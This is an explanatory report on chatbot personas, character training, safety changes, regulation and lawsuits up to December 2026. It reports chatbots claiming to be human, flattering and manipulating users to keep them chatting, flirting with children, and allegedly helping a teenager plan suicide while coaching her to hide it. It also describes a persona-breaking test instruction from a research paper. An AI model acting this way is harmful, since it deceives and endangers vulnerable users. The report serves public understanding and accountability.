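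Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the updated document, so outsiders couldn't check the changes. *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, from Senator Markey's office, objects that Meta had used the rules internally and changed them only because of Reuters' reporting.

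Comparing these standards with Claude's constitution is slightly unfair, because Meta was setting the limits of what was acceptable and noted that permitted replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But limits matter a lot when a company also trains for engagement, because training then pushes replies towards whatever the limits allow. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Common Dreams relayed an account from two people who said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained in meetings that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account.

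Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta’s Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* also covers a second Reuters report, about a retiree who set out to meet a flirtatious Meta chatbot after it invited him to New York, and did not return home. Reuters found nothing in Meta's document that prohibited a chatbot from telling users it was a real person. Anthropic forbids this when a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a human.

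### Character training, step by step

Written rules have little effect until a company trains a model on them. In June 2024, Anthropic outlined its method for character training, which is meant to give a model stable traits and values across situations. Claude wrote messages likely to bring out a trait, such as questions about its values. It then used a description of the intended character to write several replies to each message, and ranked them by how well they fitted that character. Anthropic used these rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies. People chose and adjusted the traits but did not have to rate each reply.

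The constitution is now central to this training. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that explaining the reasons for its rules makes good values more likely to develop. Askell and colleagues worry that a narrow rule could teach a model something broad about itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first. The spread of ChatGPT's goblins from one personality to the others makes such a side effect plausible, but the constitution cites no experiment on it.

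Companies keep the details of character training private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on 11 personas that ranged from loving and poetic to sycophantic and malicious.

Each persona started from a written constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

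The next step was distillation, in which one model learns from another's replies. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the in-character replies, using direct preference optimisation, the method that Soligo and colleagues used to make Gemma's replies calmer.

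In the last stage, introspection, the small model wrote its own training material. It answered ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a biography, 1,000 times each. A Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, with the same persona on both sides. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts taught it details that the constitution had left out. The conversations resemble the ones in which two copies of Claude escalated into mysticism, so developers who copy this stage should probably check for similar escalation.

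To measure the result without relying on what the models claimed about themselves, Maiya and colleagues offered them pairs of traits from a list of about 150. A model had to adopt one silently while answering an ordinary prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers gave each trait an Elo score, the rating used in chess. On the usual scale,

P(the model chooses trait A over trait B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

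where A and B stand for the traits' scores. A trait that leads by 200 points should win about 76% of the time.

The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the models had acquired much the same character. The training also suppressed opposite traits that the constitutions never mentioned. The "flourishing" persona, which is ethical and candid, became less inclined to flattery than the loving one but was otherwise similar. A company can apparently make a model kind but less flattering by wording the constitution carefully.

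### How well the trained traits last

Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their personas by adding instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. They tested whether a separate classifier could still identify the persona from each reply. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to the standard helpful assistant. Activation steering preserved personas well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training preserved them best on average.

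In a second test, the original model answered first, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The earlier reply could lead the trained model to continue as the ordinary assistant. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a persona's replies that the classifier found with the share of its identifications that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
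|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This is good evidence that training fixes a persona more firmly than a prompt does. But the test has only two turns, and telling a chatbot to stop role-playing is much cruder than spending three weeks persuading it that its true self is in love. The models were also small, and GLM 4.5 Air was both their teacher and the judge of their trait choices, so the judging may have favoured replies like its own. A developer could add activation capping to limit drift in conversation more firmly, although nobody has shown that it works in a commercial product.

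The method presumably makes bad traits durable too, since the scores average over all 11 personas, including the sycophantic and malicious ones. A company that accidentally trained a flattering persona into its chatbot couldn't count on a new system prompt to remove it.

Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious persona noticeably reduced the models' abilities. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. The drop did not occur in every model. With the loving persona, Llama's score barely changed and Gemma's rose. Qwen's result is still consistent with the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that warmth can reduce accuracy.

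### OpenAI's October 2025 changes

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies and advised on the approach. OpenAI turned its definitions of good and bad replies into detailed guides, which it used to train and evaluate the model.

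| Signs in the conversation | Users showing them each week | Drop in poor replies in real use | Drop in clinicians' tests, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

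Among about 800 million weekly users, these shares correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though some people belong to more than one group. The groups are based on signs in chats, which don't establish a diagnosis.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. If 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier might correctly flag 400 of them and wrongly flag 300 of the other 999,500, an error rate of only 0.03%. The estimate would then be 700 per million, or 0.07%, when the true share was 0.05%. It is unclear how far OpenAI corrected its estimates for such errors.

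The improvement is probably real, since it appears in all three kinds of measurement, but its size is uncertain. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of poor replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of nearly 90%. Clinicians found a drop of only 39% in difficult mental-health conversations. Their comparison was with GPT-4o, which should have made the drop larger, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the first GPT-5 had already produced over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. The conversations may have differed, but a model trained on a set of guides will also tend to do well when graded against those guides.

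Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. To see what that means, one can correct for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ (kappa) of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two clinicians each rejected half the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and an observed agreement of 74% would give a κ of 0.48. If each rejected a fifth, they would agree on 68% by chance, and the same 74% would give a κ of 0.19. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. Professionals therefore differ over what a good reply is. An automated score of 97% means the model follows OpenAI's guides, which some of those professionals would dispute.

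In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user writes that they prefer talking to chatbots over real people. The model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", then asks what makes talking to it easier or better. Platformer objected that this invites the user to continue the conversation by complimenting the chatbot. A therapist might ask much the same question to find out what the person lacks elsewhere, but a chatbot conversation doesn't end after an hour as a therapy session does.

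### Limits built into products

In 2023, Microsoft limited every Bing conversation to a fixed number of turns, whatever its content. Most later limits leave more to the user. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions with a pop-up that reads, "is this a good time for a break?" In the version OpenAI published, the two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither is labelled as a way to stop. OpenAI's announcements don't include figures on whether users stop. The company could measure the reminder's effect by showing it to a random half of users in long sessions.

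OpenAI also routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This can protect someone who has chosen an older, more agreeable model, but they may feel that a stranger has taken over the conversation, as Replika's users did after its update. The October figures don't isolate the effect of routing. OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it later estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable on a difficult test set of such conversations. That estimate covers only the models' replies, so it doesn't show whether routing sends them the right conversations.

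OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts in September 2025. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. A teenager has to accept the link, so the controls are least likely to cover those who hide their use. The age-prediction software that followed doesn't require a parent's involvement, but it will misjudge some users' ages, leaving some teenagers without the protections and some adults without certain features. No published study seems to have measured whether either system reduces harm.

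Character.AI went furthest, announcing in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime, it capped their chat time at two hours a day. They could still use its characters in more structured features, such as stories. Removing open-ended chat addresses both persona drift and emotional reliance, provided that the age checks work and teenagers don't move to another app. There appears to be no published evidence on what happened to them afterwards. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but those users were not teenagers who had lost access to a favourite character.

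In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation, according to Goa (2026) in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. Claude should use it only as a last resort, after refusing and trying to change the subject several times, and never when a user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic introduced the ability as a precaution for Claude's possible welfare, so it targets abuse and would not stop a friendly conversation in which a user is becoming deluded. Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude uses it, according to Goa. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, but it still allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

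### How much personality to allow

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that companies shouldn't build systems that seem conscious. In an August 2025 essay, he predicted that developers could soon build one by combining fluent language, memory, a personality and claims of inner experience. He expected many people to believe such a system was conscious, and some to become deluded or campaign for its rights. He also rejects the idea that AI could be conscious, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because the harms he describes come from the appearance of consciousness. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm model made participants slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, which gives him some support.

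Removing the appearance of emotion from a chatbot is difficult. A chatbot's denial that it has emotions is no better evidence than its claim to have them, and Anthropic warned that penalising emotional language could merely hide the patterns behind it. Askell and colleagues therefore don't want Claude to mask any emotional states it might have, although they ask it to use discretion in professional settings. This is a reasonable objection to training a model to deny having any emotions. It doesn't justify adding the appearance of emotion on purpose, since xAI could have left out Ani's jealousy without concealing anything about the model.

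Anthropic argues that a developer can't avoid shaping a model's character, because "even inaction is a kind of action". Askell and colleagues expect a stable, secure identity to make Claude more predictable and better able to resist users who insist its true self is different. Kevin Roose tried something similar with Sydney when he invited it to reveal its shadow self. Askell and colleagues also compare Claude to a person who makes worse decisions when anxious about failing. In the steering experiments, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made Claude cheat more, which fits this comparison.

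A stable character doesn't require as much personality as Claude has. A calm reference librarian has a stable character, and few people become deeply attached to one. The Decoder warns that the constitution's language about Claude's existence and wellbeing could affect users who already see chatbots as conscious. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* raises a similar concern about the effect of warmth on lonely and grieving people who may not understand what they are talking to. Askell and colleagues acknowledge "a commercial incentive that might affect what dispositions and traits we elicit". An experiment that held Claude's stability constant and varied its warmth would show whether users need both. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, but in a different model and without testing its stability.

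Others would let adults decide for themselves, as they do with novels, friends and bad habits. A person who wants a flirtatious chatbot and knows it is software may reasonably resent a company that forbids it. The month-long trial found no measurable average harm from warm models, and Replika's users suffered when the company withdrew a relationship they had chosen. OpenAI's personality menu and its shelved adult mode reflect this view.

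However, a persona can change what its user wants, as the replies tempting users to stay after a goodbye did. Choosing an app in the first week is weak evidence that someone agrees to such tactics in the tenth. Adults' choices therefore deserve most weight on tone and on fiction they request, and least on features designed to influence those choices. A company could apply Anthropic's standard of endorsement on reflection by asking subscribers, outside a chat, whether they want their character to object when they leave.

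## 2023 to December 2026: Regulators and courts

Until late 2025, companies mostly decided how their chatbots should treat users, and regulators could act only under older laws, such as those on data protection and unfair trade. New York and California have since introduced laws on companion chatbots, the European Union has banned some manipulation by AI, and China has written rules for services that imitate people. Families and state governments have also sued Character.AI, OpenAI and Google, but no court has found any of these companies liable in these cases.

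### Italy's fine against Replika's developer

In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority issued an order under data-protection law that led Luka to remove erotic role-play from Replika. In May 2025, it announced a €5 million fine against the company. It found that at the time of the order, Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no way of checking ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority also considered the age checks that Luka added later deficient, and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

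None of these breaches concerned how the companions behaved, and a better privacy notice would not have helped an adult who had become dependent on a companion.

### What the newer laws require

| Rule | In force since | When users must learn that they are talking to AI | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the state |
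| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | $1,000 per violation or actual damages if higher, sought by injured users |
| EU AI Act | February 2025 (manipulation), August 2026 (disclosure) | From the start, unless it is obvious | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned manipulation |
| China's measures on human-like services | July 2026 | Prominently, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use (in the December 2025 draft) | Orders and penalties from regulators |

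New York's law covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship across conversations, but it exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. In California, a company without such a procedure may not offer the chatbot. When a company knows a user is a minor, California also requires it to suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

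These reminders would have missed many of the conversations that caused concern. Kevin Roose's exchange with Sydney lasted two hours, so it would have ended before the first three-hour notice. A notice that a chatbot is artificial also does not contradict the beliefs of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied. They generally knew they were talking to software, and some had come to think it was conscious.

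An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or otherwise encouraging excessive use. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed, so California still allows companion chatbots to make adults feel guilty for saying goodbye.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation could in principle apply to such a reply, but only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The most effective goodbye line that De Freitas and colleagues tested was manipulative, but staying a minute or so longer in a chat is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if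 a company used such lines every night on someone who was losing sleep. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

China's approach comes closest to regulating engagement tuning itself. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that would bar companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal. A service would have to let users leave when they asked to, which would cover chatbots that manipulate users into staying when they say goodbye. It would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when these became extreme, and have a person take over any conversation in which a user spoke of suicide. This monitoring might help people who hide their isolation from everyone else, but it would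 also require companies to continuously examine users' most private conversations.

The United States has no federal equivalent, and Congress has considered a bill, the KIDS Act, that would broadly displace state rules on chatbots. The California Attorney General's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026) describes a May letter in which 44 attorneys general opposed the bill and asked that any federal law set a minimum that states could exceed.

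The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The commission used its power to study an industry, which it can do without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could be valuable because companies rarely publish which engagement metrics they train on.

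### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide that February. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. She said her son had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot called "Dany", according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) alleged that the company had designed its chatbots "to seem human, to gain trust" and to keep children engaged by replacing their real relationships.

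Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the others continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

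The product claims were unusual because courts developed product liability for physical goods. It lets someone hurt by a faulty ladder sue its maker, but courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book or a game as defective products. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed to imitate people. Milne, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, describes the characters as mirroring the way people write in messaging apps.

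The distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to age checks, which a company could add without changing what its characters write, but harder to apply to a persona. If a character tells a boy that it loves him, a lawyer could call the statement expression or blame the design that made the program talk like a girlfriend. At trial, a court would have had to decide how much of the alleged harm came from each.

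Character.AI also relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restrictions, including many court awards of damages. It cited older cases in which courts had rejected claims that music, films or games caused a suicide, and argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its product with protected media but, in her view, had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression.

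*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, criticises the judge's First Amendment analysis as cursory. The objection has some force, because a person can value a story without knowing or caring who wrote it, and users had written many of the characters themselves. But nobody at the company chose the particular sentences that Setzer received. Persona tuning complicates both arguments. When a company writes a character's jealousy into a system prompt, as xAI did for Ani, the output looks more like the company's own expression, and also more like a deliberate design choice for which the company could be responsible.

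The case ended before anyone resolved this question. On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement was still pending in February, when lawyers were disputing the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC17 News reports that Character.AI and the plaintiffs' lawyers then issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on young people's safety. The settlement terms are not public.

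A settlement isn't an admission or a finding of liability. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but later plaintiffs can use its distinction between the app and the app's ideas to frame their claims.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

The day after the Garcia settlement became public, Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in state court. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls the app "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product" and alleges that the company designed its characters to attract children, putting engagement ahead of their wellbeing. It quotes the company's help page, which told users that characters are "good at pretending to be real".

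Both founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that a Google engineer publicly declared sentient in 2022. Kentucky's complaint alleges that Google held LaMDA back over safety concerns, and that the founders released a similar product despite knowing of those concerns. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a start-up could move faster. The remark shows that he knew open-ended output carried risk, but not that he expected emotional dependence in particular.

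Kentucky also argues that minors can easily evade Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat by giving a false birth date. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company has called its restrictions "extraordinary steps" that are in many respects more conservative than those of its competitors. Both statements could be true, since even strict restrictions on minors don't protect a child whom the app treats as an adult.

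### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of its chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that the company's court filings showed large legal fees and a platform that cost more to run than it earned.

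Under US law, bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits but not government lawsuits to enforce laws that protect the public. The filing therefore did not automatically stop a case like Kentucky's, although the state would have to go through the bankruptcy process to collect any money it won.

Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. A year earlier, it had demanded that the company remove Disney characters, complaining that some of the platform's chatbots were sexually exploitative. A different bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million for the consumer app and its users' accounts. It was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder the next day. Dupré thinks the name mocks two phrases the characters often use. Under pressure from the court, Character.AI later identified the bidder's backer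 as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale of Character.AI user data. According to Giella, the sale included the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The records were linked to users' profiles, internet addresses and the "risk scores" that Character.AI had given to some users. People had told the characters about eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The states argued that the buyer would have no duty to honour requests to delete this material. They also accused the company of breaking its promise never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The court appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to examine the sale.

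Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.AI rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs will continue to run the platform and that the information moves with it so people can keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18, and data associated with them, will not transfer.

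The exclusion addresses much of the states' objection about children, but it depends on Character.AI knowing which users are children. If Kentucky is right about false birth dates, some children's chats will transfer as adults' chats. The announcement also leaves unclear what happens to messages that an 18-year-old user sent at 15.

An adult who has talked to the same character for two years may want the platform to survive with its memory intact, and deleting everything would cause a loss like the one Replika's users experienced. But a new owner could also use the chat histories to learn which replies keep people talking, as Chai did with its own users' conversations. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to "high safety and privacy standards", but that is weaker protection than a court order limiting how the buyer may use the chats.

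The court first planned to consider the sale on 3 and 4 December, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The hearing is now due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month if the judge approves it. Immersive Holdings LLC is the reserve bidder.

### The suits against OpenAI

The best-known private case against OpenAI began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o's memory, flattery and displays of empathy to make users dependent, and released the model without adequate testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court response, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, that he had struggled with suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that ChatGPT had suggested more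 than 100 times that he seek help.

If that count is accurate, it matters to the case, but it doesn't show whether the other replies were safe. In Juneja and Lomidze's audit, for instance, Replika handled an explicit emergency well but supported a dangerous plan in another scenario.

More suits followed, including several over delusions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen earlier complaints from the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners. The group and its partners filed four more on 14 October 2026. A California court is handling many of the earlier cases together, so one set of rulings could affect many families.

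On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over such harms, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance, product liability and deceptive trade practices. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT "feigns human compassion" to gather data from children, and that some of them are addicted to it. It also alleges that the memory feature drew users "further and further into engagement" by simulating a personal connection. Florida describes ChatGPT's sycophancy as "designed to act like a friend" to teenagers, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and an order preventing OpenAI from collecting certain data from children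 under 13 without their parents' consent.

The evidence for these allegations is uneven. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving a chatbot memory made little difference to most outcomes. This weakens Florida's claim about memory, although the participants were adults and used a different model. But OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI uses conversations to improve its models by default, but that doesn't show that it made ChatGPT sound compassionate in order to collect them.

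On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states also cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Many of the arguments resemble those in the states' litigation against Meta over social media, which Meta settled in August.

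A deception claim may be easier to prove than a wrongful-death claim, because a state can focus on whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading without first establishing what caused any one user's illness. A family suing for wrongful death has to show that the chatbot helped cause a particular death, which is very hard when the person was already ill.

The states' most useful evidence on engagement may be Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting that OpenAI chose the flattering update of April 2025 partly because testers came back to it more often. This would support a claim that the company valued return visits. To show that it set out to make people dependent, the states would need more, such as internal messages in which staff recognised the dependence and treated it as a benefit. OpenAI still says publicly that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention. Florida's case and the eight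 newer ones are in nine different state courts, so judges could reach different conclusions about much the same conduct.

### The suits over Gemini

Google first faced a major suit over Gemini's persona in March 2026. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, who had died by suicide at 36, alleged that Gemini had presented itself as his son's sentient wife and drawn him into a delusion. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company also said that its models were not perfect.

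A suit filed on 4 November concerns a 13-year-old whom her lawyers call Emma. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by those lawyers, alleges that Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She survived. She had started using Gemini in December 2025 through AI Mode in Google's search engine, on a school-issued computer, and by March was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The lawyers also allege that Google released the model knowing it was more dangerous than earlier ones. Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026) reported the case two days after the filing.

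Emma's claims include defective design, failure to warn and a violation of California's companion chatbot law. The last claim could test whether that law covers AI Mode. Google offers AI Mode as a way to search, so it can argue that the law was meant for products like Replika. But the legal definition depends partly on whether a chatbot can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship, and thousands of messages a month would be evidence that AI Mode can. The law's extra protections for minors apply only when a company knows that the user is a minor. Google might find it harder to deny knowing this about a child using a school account than about an anonymous visitor.
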